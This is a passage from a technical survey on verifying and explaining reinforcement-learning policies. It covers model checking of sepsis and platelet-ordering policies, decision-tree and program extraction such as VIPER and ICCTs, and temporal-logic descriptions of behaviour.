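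He then trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons, far larger than the Turtlebot networks that were already difficult to verify. The network first learned to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had computed. During further training, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The finished policy had a survival probability of 0.8751, the best possible. Its chain still contained all 717 states because all were reachable, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

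The queries show how the policy reaches that figure. About 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors. Just over half receive the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point, and about 10% receive the maximum dose of both.

Pruning the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival more than pruning any other input, and the shuffling test ranked the same input first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy depends more on past dosing than on the patient's changing condition, and may have learned a rule such as "continue or adjust the last dose". Such a rule could fail for patients whose doses and conditions are related differently than in the model. Performance figures could not have exposed this problem, because the policy's survival probability was already optimal.

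One of the temporal queries adds little to this. Gross reports that a patient reaches, with probability 1.0, a state where the past dose is the most important input, but 93.4% of states have that label, so reaching one is hard to avoid. The probability that a patient stays in such states from admission to the end would have been more informative.

Alternatively, the network may depend on the last dose only because it was a convenient way to tell the clusters apart. The network always receives the same 47 numbers for a given cluster, so it could copy the optimal policy just by distinguishing the clusters. This explanation gives no more reason to trust the policy with real patients, whose measurements would not match any cluster exactly.

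### Platelet orders

Platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding, keep for only about five days after donation. In a second case study, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trains a policy to order them for a regional blood bank, using a model inspired by Dutch data. The policy's inputs include the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages and any pending order. It orders between 0 and 30 units on weekdays and none at weekends. The penalty for each missing unit is five times that for an expired one.

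Building only the reachable states helped greatly here, since the full MDP has 1,684,220 states and the chain for stockouts has 5,209. Under the trained policy, the stock runs out within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) with probability 0.029 and reaches full capacity with probability 0.0105. The full MDP was still small enough to check, and the lowest achievable probabilities were about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a stockout and zero for a full inventory. The comparison is not entirely fair because the trained policy also had to limit expired stock, but a stockout risk about 90 million times the minimum suggests that training left much room for improvement.

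The most practical result comes from an "until" query, which gives a probability of 0.015 that the stock stays at five units or more until it runs out. About half of all stockouts therefore come from a single surge in demand, and a low-stock alarm set at five units would give a manager no warning of these stockouts.

Gross also tested the effect of the larger orders. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the reachable states. He changed all these orders to 6 units, kept the rest of the policy, and rebuilt the chain. The stockout probability fell from 0.029 to 0.0287, and the probability of a full inventory from 0.0105 to 0.0103. He infers that the policy orders 14 units when it already has plenty in stock. But the policy may instead order more on the following days to make up the difference, or it may seldom visit these states, since 11.8% of the reachable states could account for far fewer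 than 11.8% of days. The test does show that, in this model, the exact size of these orders hardly affects either risk. It doesn't show whether smaller orders would reduce waste, because platelets expire with age even when the store isn't full.

Pruning had larger effects. Removing the count of the freshest units raised the stockout probability by 1,048%, to about one in three, and removing the count of the next freshest raised it by 883%. Removing the pending order had no effect. In Gross's model, each order arrives before the policy places the next one, so the pending order can't add any information to the stock figures when the policy decides. Gross instead takes the result as a sign that the policy infers enough from the stock alone.

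The case is relevant to production and stock control because factories also order parts under uncertain demand. It shows that someone with an adequate model can check an opaque ordering policy before using it and find out which orders matter, although a factory with thousands of interacting parts would need a far larger model than one for a single product. The case also gives some support to the claim that opacity is a barrier to adoption, because Gross cites a research roadmap on inventory control by Boute and colleagues that names the black-box nature of deep policies as a major barrier. This is again the judgement of researchers rather than an example of a blood bank refusing a policy.

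### "Why not?" and "when?"

People often ask why a system did not do what they expected. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer such questions for teams of agents. In their example, three rescue robots have to fight a fire, remove an obstacle and reach a victim. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. The method turns the expected order of events into a formula in PCTL*, an extension of PCTL:

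P>0[F(obstacle removed by I and II ∧ F(fire fought by II))]

The formula is true if the policy has any chance of producing that order of events. The researchers check it on an abstract model that records only which robot has completed which task. They build this model from sample runs and estimate its probabilities by counting. If the formula is false, they run the policy again from the states that came closest to satisfying it, in case the first samples missed something. If it is still false, an algorithm compares the states in which robots completed the failed task with the other states, and finds the shortest condition that separates them. A template turns this condition into a sentence that gives the reason for the failure, such as that the fire takes two robots. The algorithm then corrects that part of the query and looks for the next failure, until it has explained them all.

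Because the model is built from samples, a "no" answer is highly likely to be correct but not certain. A "yes" can also mislead, since P>0 holds even for an order of events that would happen once in a million runs. The abstraction may also join pieces of different runs into a sequence that no single run could follow. Boggess and colleagues applied the method to teams of up to nine agents, and checking a query took seconds.

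Storm can answer "when?" questions by computing the expected number of steps until an event. In the platelet study, most order sizes occur fairly soon, an order of 19 units takes about 400 million steps on average, and several sizes never occur. Expected times can be misleading when the event might never happen. The cart stops with probability 0.972, but its expected time to stop is infinite because in the remaining runs it crashes and never stops. Computing the probability of stopping by a deadline avoids this problem. The cart stops within four steps with probability 0.891 and within five with probability 0.972.

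*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) explains an action by forecasting the outcomes to expect at each later time step. It learns these forecasts from experience, so it does not need a model. The forecasts show when the policy is likely to collect its rewards, but they are estimates, whereas a model checker computes the probabilities from a model.

### What counts as a cause

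Christel Baier and her collaborators have defined causes in Markov models in terms of probability. In one definition, a set of states causes an effect if it comes before the effect and reaching the set makes the effect more likely. In an MDP, this must hold under every policy that can reach the set. A second definition, for Markov chains, requires that practically every run with the effect passes through the cause first, and that the effect has at least a chosen probability p once the cause has been reached.

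For the cart, the collision probability is 0.028 at the start, 0.19 at (2, 2) and 0.1 at (1, 1). Reaching either of the last two states raises the probability, and every run that ends in a collision passes through at least one of them, so together they satisfy the second definition for p = 0.1. The state (4, 2) is not a cause under the first definition, because every run goes through it and reaching it leaves the probability at 0.028. A factory could sound an alarm when the cart reaches (2, 2) or (1, 1). The alarm would go off in 19% of runs and precede every collision, but about 85% of the runs that trigger it would end in a safe stop.

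An event can raise the probability of an outcome without causing it in the everyday sense. If the cart had a lamp that lit up whenever the brake failed, the lit lamp would raise the probability of a collision as much as the failure does, but removing the bulb would not prevent any collisions. To find out what a decision contributes, one has to change it. If the cart braked at six cells instead of keeping its speed, its collision probability would fall from 0.028 to 0.0118, so in the model, the choice to keep speed at six cells accounts for more than half of the risk. Gross ran the same kind of test by replacing the 14-unit orders.

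Removing an input also reveals a causal effect of a sort, but only the effect of replacing the real value with zero in this network. A distance of zero means that the obstacle is immediately ahead, so a network with the cart's policy would always brake, and the collision probability would fall to 0.002. If the constant were six instead, the network would never brake and the cart would certainly crash. The same input could therefore look unnecessary or essential for safety, depending on the constant that replaces it.

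The platelet results are open to the same doubt. A sensible buyer who saw no fresh stock would order more, making stockouts rarer, but the policy's stockouts became more than eleven times as likely. The policy may have learned a strange rule, or the zeros may have created combinations of stock that were rare in training, and the percentage does not show which.

Gross and Spieker also conclude that an input does not influence an aspect of safety if removing it leaves the probability unchanged, but this does not always follow. If the cart had two identical distance sensors, removing either one might change nothing, even though removing both would be disastrous. In a toy stock-market task, their policy avoided bankruptcy with probability 1 both with and without the selling price. A policy that never bought anything would also avoid bankruptcy, so the price might still affect every trade without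 affecting that result.

Pruning therefore shows that the network's behaviour depends on an input, but only for the replacement value tested. It does not show that the quantity the input represents causes the real-world outcome. A sepsis policy can depend heavily on the last dose of fluid even if that dose did nothing for the patient, because doctors may have given more fluid to sicker patients. Repeating the test with several plausible replacement values would make it more reliable, and removing inputs in pairs would catch some that duplicate each other.

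### Putting the results into words

Most people find a list of states and probabilities hard to use. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, tried to make such results readable, working with a simulated cleaning robot. They used Storm to find states in which the policy's next action could lead directly to a failure. They gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task, the state and the action, and asked it what had gone wrong and what the robot should have done. Then they forced the policy to take the suggested actions and checked the chain again.

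The probability of running out of energy fell from 0.603 to 0.406, whereas taking the policy's own second choice instead raised it to 0.660. The wording of the task description had a large effect, and a version written for the energy problem lowered the probability to 0.265. The researchers reviewed 44 of the explanations and judged about three quarters to be correct, though they acknowledge that this judgment may be subjective. Model checking verified only the effect of the new actions, and a suggested action can be right even when the explanation for it is wrong.

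In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested what language models know about the environments they describe. They asked questions with exact answers, such as which action is best in a state or whether a group of states contains a dead end, and favoured difficult cases. Across seven small environments, Qwen3.5 scored 85%, Gemma 4 31B 70%, random answers 51% and the very small Gemma 3 1B 43%. Qwen3.5 was almost perfect on the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, goat and cabbage, which may have been in its training data. On a job-shop scheduling task, the closest of the seven to manufacturing, it scored 59%, compared with 53% for random answers.

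These questions are about the environment and its best actions, not about why a particular policy chose its actions. A language model could answer all of them correctly and still invent a reason for what the network did. But a model that often mistakes the best action for the worst is unlikely to explain a policy's errors well. The study covered only three open-weight models, and others may do better.

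### When the model is wrong

The main objection to this work is that every result depends on the model. Storm computed the sepsis policy's survival probability to four decimal places, but those digits reflect only the precision of the calculation. The transition probabilities come from hospital records from 2001 to 2012, and the model has up to 17,900 combinations of state and treatment, which is more than the number of patients in the data, although each patient contributed several decisions. The benchmark comes with a warning against using it to guide medical practice.

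One reply is to keep the uncertain number as a variable. If the cart's brake fails with probability q, the probability of a collision from six cells is

q²(1 − q) + q(q(1 − q) + q) = q²(3 − 2q).

This gives 0.028 for q = 0.1 and 0.216 for the wet floor, where q = 0.3. An engineer who knew only that q was between 0.05 and 0.15 could report a range from about 0.007 to 0.061. If the cart braked at six cells, the formula would be q²(1 + 2q − 2q²), which is lower by 2q²(1 − q)². This difference is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the engineer can conclude that braking earlier is safer without knowing the true failure rate.

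A range for q does not help if the structure of the model is wrong. Suppose the brake always fails when the floor is wet, which is one day in ten, and always works otherwise. Its average failure rate is still one in ten, but the collision probability rises from 0.028 to 0.1 because the failures all occur on the same days. Adding the state of the floor to the model fixes this. Gross suggests the same approach for treatments that depend on a patient's history, although this requires more states and transitions.

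An engineer will add the floor to the model only if she suspects that it matters. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025) contrasts model checking with testing methods that search simulations for failures. Such a search provides no guarantees, but in a more detailed simulator it may find an event that the model left out. The engineer can also check the model against the cart's log. If the log recorded 30 brake failures in 100 attempts, she would have to abandon the figure of 0.028. If most of those failures happened on the same few days, she would have to abandon the formula as well.

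## Policies written as decision trees and programs

A policy written as a decision tree gives an engineer a rule she can read. A model checker can compute the cart's risk without such a rule, because it needs only the action that the policy takes in each state. Each inner node of the tree compares an input with a threshold, and the results of these comparisons lead to a leaf that holds the action to take. Programs can express more than trees, since they can also do arithmetic and use earlier sensor readings.

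### The cart's policy as a tree

The cart's table fits into a tree with four tests:

```
if v ≤ 0:        keep
else if v ≤ 1:
    if d ≤ 2:    brake
    else:        keep
else:
    if d ≤ 5:    brake
    else:        keep
```

Each of the five leaves corresponds to one row of the table, so the tree and the table agree in every state. No tree with tests of this kind can be smaller, because it needs four different tests. The policy picks "keep" at v = 0 and "brake" at v = 1 when the obstacle is two cells away. These two states differ only in v, so only the test v ≤ 0 can separate them. Likewise, separating (3, 1) from (3, 2) requires v ≤ 1, separating (2, 1) from (3, 1) requires d ≤ 2, and separating (5, 2) from (6, 2) requires d ≤ 5.

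A person can check some specifications of a decision tree by following its branches. For example, the cart always brakes at speed 2 within five cells of the obstacle, because every such state fails the tests v ≤ 0 and v ≤ 1, passes d ≤ 5 and reaches "brake". This holds even if d is a real number. Proving the same property for a network takes a query to a verifier. Computing the collision probability still requires a model of the brake. From six cells away, the probability is 0.028 as before, because the tree induces the same Markov chain.

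### What a proof about a tree covers

An engineer can train a decision tree directly and use it to control the cart, or train a network and extract a tree from it to use as the controller. She can also keep the network as the controller and use the extracted tree only as a surrogate. A proof about the tree applies to the cart's behavior only in the first two cases, because in the third the network controls the cart.

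Suppose a network agrees with the cart's tree everywhere except at (4, 2), where the network keeps the cart's speed unchanged. Within six cells of the obstacle, the network and the tree agree in 17 of the 18 combinations of distance and speed. A model checker would correctly find a collision probability of 0.028 for the tree. But the network would take the cart from (4, 2) to (2, 2) every time and crash it with probability 0.19.

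High agreement on single steps doesn't guarantee agreement over a whole run. If a surrogate agrees with the network on each step with independent probability 99%, it agrees on all of 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Real disagreements are seldom independent, because they occur in particular states. A tree that is wrong in a state that every run visits will never match a whole run, while a tree whose errors all lie in one rare state will match nearly every run. Average agreement doesn't distinguish these cases. The relevant states for measuring agreement are those the network visits if the tree is a surrogate, and those the tree visits if it replaces the network. These may be quite different once the tree has made a mistake.

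A verifier can check whether the tree always agrees with the network. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as "v = 2 and d ≤ 5", and the verifier searches that box for an input where the network chooses a different action from the tree. If it returns UNSAT for all five leaves, the tree is a perfectly faithful explanation, and every proof about the tree also holds for the network. But this requires verifying the network, which the tree was supposed to avoid. An investigator needs to check only the leaf that covers the moment of the accident, which takes one query.

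### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that extracts a decision tree from a trained network to run in its place. VIPER builds on DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached with the actions it would have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. The learner has to act for itself because its mistakes lead to states that the expert would never have reached.

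DAgger treats all wrong actions alike, and VIPER weights them by how much they could cost. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and let V(s) be the reward to expect from following the network throughout. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum runs over all actions a.

Suppose the cart's only reward is −1 for a collision, and the network represents the cart's usual policy. The network then has the following weights.

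| State (d, v) | Network's action | Collision probability after "brake" | After "keep" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (2, 2) | brake | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 |
| (4, 2) | brake | 0.028 | 0.19 | 0.162 |
| (2, 1) | brake | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| (3, 1) | keep | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (6, 2) | keep | 0.0118 | 0.028 | 0 |

The last two states have no weight because the network already takes the riskier action there, so with this reward VIPER could return a tree that always brakes. The engineer would have to add a reward for getting close to the obstacle, because the weights reflect only what the reward includes.

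Each round of VIPER has four steps:

1. Run the current tree, or the network in the first round, and record the states it visits.
2. Label these states with the network's actions and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Train a tree on this set with CART, a standard algorithm for decision trees.

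After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the losses from the tree's deviations, V(s) − Q(s, a) for each action a that it takes, add up over its own runs to exactly its shortfall against the network. For example, every run of the cart passes through (4, 2), where keeping its speed loses 0.162, the difference between 0.19 and 0.028. They also construct a task in which one policy departs from the best policy once per run and earns nothing, while another departs from it at almost every step and earns nearly the maximum. A high rate of agreement is therefore not, by itself, evidence of good performance.

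VIPER's guarantee that the imitating policy will perform nearly as well as the network requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have. For trees, VIPER is therefore a heuristic, and the tree it produces has to be verified.

On the video game Pong, VIPER's tree had 769 nodes and matched the network's perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues then computed how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed, which took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, an early network verifier, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. However, Reluplex was analysing a separately trained network, and verifiers have improved a great deal since.

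Bastani and colleagues also tested VIPER on a simpler version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They knew the exact motion of the ball, so they could verify the whole game instead of single decisions. To show that the paddle never loses, they only had to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3, a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, found a losing start near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers found the part of the tree responsible and added one test at the top. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem.

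The original network did not lose from that start, although it may lose from others that nobody has found. The extraction introduced the fault, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have blamed the network for a mistake it didn't make. Ease of repair is also the best argument for running the tree instead of the network, because an engineer can add one test to a tree and know which states it affects, while changing a few weights in a network can alter its actions almost anywhere.

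In cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, a decision tree with a single test earned a perfect reward. The Z3 solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and for a linear approximation of the physics. Perfect reward didn't guarantee that the system would settle at its target, a property called stability. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, and Bastani and colleagues got a stable tree only by imitating a controller from classical control theory.

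### Policies as programs

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) replaced networks with short programs. Their language has arithmetic, conditions, and operators that look up or sum recent sensor readings. The engineer supplies a sketch, a program with gaps. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers, and left open the constants and the conditions for switching. PID controllers, the most common controllers in industry, compute their output from the present error, the sum of recent errors and the rate at which the error is changing.

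The search starts from a trained network. At each step, it looks for programs similar to the current one and chooses the one whose outputs are closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations. From time to time, it runs the program and adds the situations encountered to the set, for the same reason as DAgger. Without these additions, or without the sketch, twelve hours of searching did not produce a program that could finish a lap. The program's readable form therefore came largely from the engineer, who had to know in advance that switching between PID controllers was a good way to drive.

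One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is almost in the middle of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Otherwise, it aims for 0.40. The programs were slower than the network, by 13% on an easy track and 45% on a harder one. But they steered more smoothly, and they completed all four tracks they had not trained on, whereas the network crashed on every one. A sketch that rules out complicated behaviour may also rule out behaviour that works on only one track.

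Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property about the program. The first limits how sharply it can change its acceleration or steering while the relevant sensor readings are nearly steady. The second puts absolute bounds on its commands, though the simulator already restricts them to a narrower range. Both properties concern the program alone, so they do not rule out a crash.

Later work has simplified the search. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports pendulum swing-up programs that perform almost as well as the policies they imitate.

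### Trees trained by gradient descent

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy in small steps, by following the slope of the expected reward. A tree has no useful slope, because moving a threshold slightly either changes nothing or switches an action outright. One solution is a soft tree, in which each node computes

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

from the inputs x, their weights w, a threshold b and a steepness α. The node sends a share y of the decision down one branch and the rest down the other. Training works, but a person can't read the result, because every node uses every input and every leaf contributes to every action. Researchers therefore used to convert the soft tree after training. They kept only the most heavily weighted input at each node and turned the share into a yes-or-no choice.

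Converting a soft tree into a hard one can ruin the policy. In a lane-keeping task reported in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a soft tree's score fell from 465 to −43,526 after conversion. The paper also describes Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), a method first presented in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022). An ICCT always acts as a hard tree with one input per node, even during training, so it needs no conversion afterwards. The training algorithm treats the tree's choices as soft only when it computes the gradient.

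ICCTs produce continuous commands such as a steering angle, so each leaf holds a small linear formula instead of a fixed action. In the Lunar Lander game, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2 when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero.

Paleja and colleagues, several of whom worked at Ford, call the lack of interpretability "a fundamental barrier to adoption", but they don't describe any carmaker rejecting a controller for this reason. They report that ICCTs match or outperform baselines by up to 33% in driving tasks, use 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks, and can be verified in linear time, though each claim depends on what ICCTs are compared with.

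The reported 33% gain for interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) is over the average score of three neural networks of different sizes, on one of six tasks, a simulated ring road with several lanes. The best ICCT scored 1,281, and the networks scored 646, 1,240 and 1,012, an average of 966. The best ICCT beat the best network by about 3%. The reported parameter comparison is between ICCTs with 141 to 269 parameters and the largest network, which had 83,458. The best network had 3,266, about 12 times as many as the best ICCT.

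Linear time means the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. An algorithm finds the box of inputs that leads to each leaf and computes the range of the leaf's formula over that box. This can verify properties of a single decision, such as whether the car could ever accelerate hard with a person five metres ahead, but not whether the car will hit the person. The number of nodes can double with each extra level of depth, so a linear-time algorithm may still be slow on a deep tree.

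A tree can drive unsafely even when a reader can follow every decision it makes. On a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, an ICCT with four leaves and two inputs per leaf made no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. A simpler version, with four leaves and one input per leaf, made 30.

### Small trees when the model is known

Engineers with a full model of the system can compute a good policy without learning and then look for a tree that represents it. dtControl, a tool by Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), builds such trees for controllers that other software has already proven correct. Because the tree reproduces the controller's choices exactly, the proof also applies to the tree.

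Such controllers often permit several actions in a state, and dtControl can choose among them to keep the tree small. For example, a stopped cart stays where it is whether the controller picks "keep" or "brake". If the tree may choose either action at v = 0, it no longer needs the test v ≤ 0, and three tests are enough. In five of ten case studies, the tool's trees needed fewer than ten tests. Version 2.0 (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) lets engineers suggest tests based on their knowledge of the system, which makes the trees smaller. A tree can also describe the set of actions that a shield permits.

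Trees can be made even smaller if the policy itself may change. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mapping a given policy into a tree from synthesising the best policy among all trees of a limited depth. In its example of a robot in a slippery maze, the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps.

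The cart example has a similar trade-off. A tree with the single test d ≤ 5 would brake at any speed within five cells of the obstacle. Starting from six cells, the cart would crash with probability 0.020 instead of 0.028, and it would usually stop three cells away instead of two. The smaller tree is therefore safer, but the factory would have to accept the longer gap.

dtPaynt, a tool built by Andriushchenko and colleagues, searches through sets of possible trees. For each set, it computes the best policy that uses only actions available to some tree in the set. This policy may be too complicated for any single tree, so its value is an upper limit on what the trees can achieve. If the limit is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the whole set. Otherwise, it uses a solver to check whether a tree in the set can represent the policy. If one can, that tree becomes the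 new best; if not, dtPaynt splits the set in two and examines each half. The search would eventually find the best tree, but the problem is NP-hard, and in most of the experiments the tool reached its 20-minute limit first.

On a model of a consensus protocol, dtPaynt found a tree about 38 times smaller than dtControl's. The smaller tree had a value of 0.93, on a scale where 0 is acting at random and 1 is the best possible. For a model with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt started from dtControl's tree and replaced one part after another, reducing the tree from 236 tests to 22 with a value of 0.99. It did worse on models where good trees need more than eight levels, and reached only 0.76 in one maze.

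A value of 0.99 can seem safer than it is. Suppose that acting at random led to a collision in half of all runs, and the best policy in one run in a thousand. Giving up 1% of the difference would raise the collision probability about sixfold, from 0.001 to 0.006. For a safety function, an engineer should set the limit on the risk rather than on this value.

These experiments also provide some evidence that Rudin's argument about simple models applies to policies. In some of the tasks that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied, a tree of depth 2 was optimal, but the optimal policy that Storm computed did not fit into a tree of depth 5. Neither Storm nor network training selects for simple policies, so a large tree extracted from a network may reflect arbitrary choices between equally good actions.

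### Policies and explanations from language models

Language models can write policies as code or as the weights of a network. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave two language models a formal model of a task, a requirement in PCTL and the shape of a small network, and had them fill in every weight without any training. Storm then computed the probability that the policy met the requirement. If the policy fell short, the language model received the result with some sample states and tried again.

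This is possible because a network can contain exact rules. For a whole-number input f and a threshold c, two neurons compute

max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c),

which is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the next layer can then check whether two such conditions hold together. The cart's policy amounts to two rules, "brake if v ≥ 2 and d ≤ 5" and "brake if v ≥ 1 and d ≤ 2", so it would take eight neurons in one layer and two in the next. Someone who knew the construction might be able to read the rules back out of the weights. Gross does not test this, and what his method delivers is a verified network rather than a readable program.

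In all 18 runs on three small tasks, the language model's first network achieved the best possible probability. Storm can compute an optimal policy from the same formal model, so the more interesting result is that four of six networks written for a transport task with two jobs also completed three jobs. In another experiment, the policy had to maintain a fuel reserve. One language model edited its network to agree better with a set of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network stopped meeting the fuel requirement. Only verification revealed this fault, as with VIPER's tree for the simplified Pong. After a round of feedback from Storm, the network met the requirement again.

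*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) uses programs as policies for job-shop scheduling, which means deciding which job each machine in a factory should do next. A language model then describes the finished program in ordinary English. The paper argues that programs can offer industry the formal guarantees that networks usually cannot, but under the heading of verification it shows a plot of the program's decisions, which is not a proof. The English description also needs checking. A reader can compare it with the program, which is impossible when a language model describes a network.

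### What readability costs

The table compares readable policies with networks on the same tasks, using results from Bastani et al., Verma et al. and Paleja et al. Higher scores and lower lap times are better. Where there were several networks, the table shows the best one.

| Task | Readable policy | Its result | Network's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | Tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
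| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Racing, easier track | Program | 61.6 s | 54.3 s |
| Racing, harder track | Program | 158.9 s | 109.7 s |
| Lunar Lander | ICCT, 8 leaves with 1 input each | 190 | 299 |
| Lunar Lander | ICCT, 8 leaves with all 8 inputs each | 301 | 299 |
| Ring road with several lanes | ICCT, 16 leaves with 3 inputs each | 1,281 | 1,240 |

Policies written as trees or programs often match neural networks on these tasks, but some of those in the table are barely readable. A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for anyone to understand as a whole, and even one with 769 is hard to simulate by hand. Lunar Lander shows the trade-off between readability and performance most clearly, because the number of leaves stays the same. With one input per leaf, the ICCT scores just under the 200 points that count as a successful landing. It scores 258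 with two inputs and 276 with three. With all eight it matches the network, but each leaf then contains two eight-term formulas.

An algorithm can still verify a decision tree quickly when the tree is too large for people to read. Deploying such a tree therefore makes proofs easier but does little to help people understand the controller.

How an engineer obtains the tree also affects how well it performs. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that imitation produces poor trees when no tree fits the network well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not get the best performance for their size. A small tree that copies a complicated policy uses its few tests on details it can't reproduce, when a different policy might have suited it better. Paleja and colleagues report more mixed results. Their imitation tree for Lunar Lander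 scored 185, far below the network, but on a figure-eight road, an imitation tree with 16 leaves scored 1,114 and slightly outperformed both the network it copied and every ICCT.

All these policies received inputs with a clear meaning, such as positions and speeds. The network that VIPER imitated on Pong took the screen image as input, but the tree needed a separate program to supply the ball's position. If a neural network computes the cart's distance reading from camera images, an error in that reading may cause a crash even when the tree is perfectly readable. The researchers who made the comparisons were also proposing readable policies, and they chose the tasks. Their results show that policies can be readable with little loss of performance in control problems with a few dozen meaningful inputs. There is little evidence either way for larger problems.

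Trees grow with the task partly because each test uses only one input. The single test d ≤ 3v − 1 determines exactly when the cart brakes at all three speeds. An ordinary tree has to approximate this sloping boundary with steps, and each additional speed would require two more tests. A cart with ten speeds above zero would need 20 tests if the same rule applied throughout. dtControl can use sloping tests, and the formulas in an ICCT's leaves serve a similar purpose, but these tests are harder to understand at a glance. A floor manager can compare d ≤ 5 with a line painted five cells from the obstacle, but to use d ≤ 3v − 1 she has to know the cart's speed and do the arithmetic.

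## Temporal-logic formulas and automata as descriptions of behaviour

A decision tree gives the cart's action in each state, but the reader has to work out what behaviour those actions produce over a whole run. A temporal-logic formula describes the run directly. People can write a formula before training and reward the agent for satisfying it, or an algorithm can infer one from a trained policy. Even if the two formulas are identical, the written one records what the designers wanted, while the inferred one summarises how the policy has behaved.

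### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, into statements that are true or false of a single run. It shares the operators F ("eventually") and U ("until") with PCTL, and also uses G ("always"). The table applies these operators to a run that starts seven cells from the obstacle at speed 2, with brakes that work every time.

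| Formula | Meaning for the cart | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬collided | It never collides | True |
| F (v = 0) | It stops at some point | True |
| (v = 2) U (d ≤ 5) | It stays at speed 2 until the obstacle is within five cells | True |
| (d ≥ 3) U (v = 0) | It stays at least three cells away until it stops | False |

The last formula fails because the cart is still moving when it reaches two cells. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that even researchers misread formulas this short. A policy satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do, so the cart's policy does not satisfy G ¬collided, even though about 98% of its runs from seven cells satisfy it. PCTL deals with this by adding probabilities.

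Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the operators and lets propositions compare a quantity with a threshold. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must reach a goal within five seconds and stay in a safe region throughout. For the cart, G[0,5] (d ≥ 1) means that it stays at least one cell from the obstacle for five steps.

STL also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. A comparison such as d ≥ 1 scores d − 1. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. In the run above, the distances are 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, so d − 1 is 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The robustness of G[0,5] (d ≥ 1) is the lowest of these values, 1.

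This score measures a margin in cells, not risk. If the first brake fails and the next two work, the distances are 7, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the robustness is again 1. But in this run the cart was three cells away at speed 2, where the probability of a collision is 0.109, while the risk in the previous run never rose above 0.02. Ranking runs by robustness would therefore overlook the near miss.

### From a formula to an automaton

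Suppose a more capable cart can drive both ways along its track. It has to collect a part at a loading bay, then take it to an assembly station, without ever colliding:

F (bay ∧ F station) ∧ G ¬collided

A program can turn this formula into an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, where each arrow has a condition called a guard. One way to build it is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy:

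- In q₀, the whole formula remains. The automaton stays here until the cart reaches the bay.
- In q₁, F station ∧ G ¬collided remains, because the cart has been to the bay.
- In q₂, only G ¬collided remains. A run that ends here satisfies the formula.
- A collision leads to a trap state with no way out, because nothing later can repair the violation.

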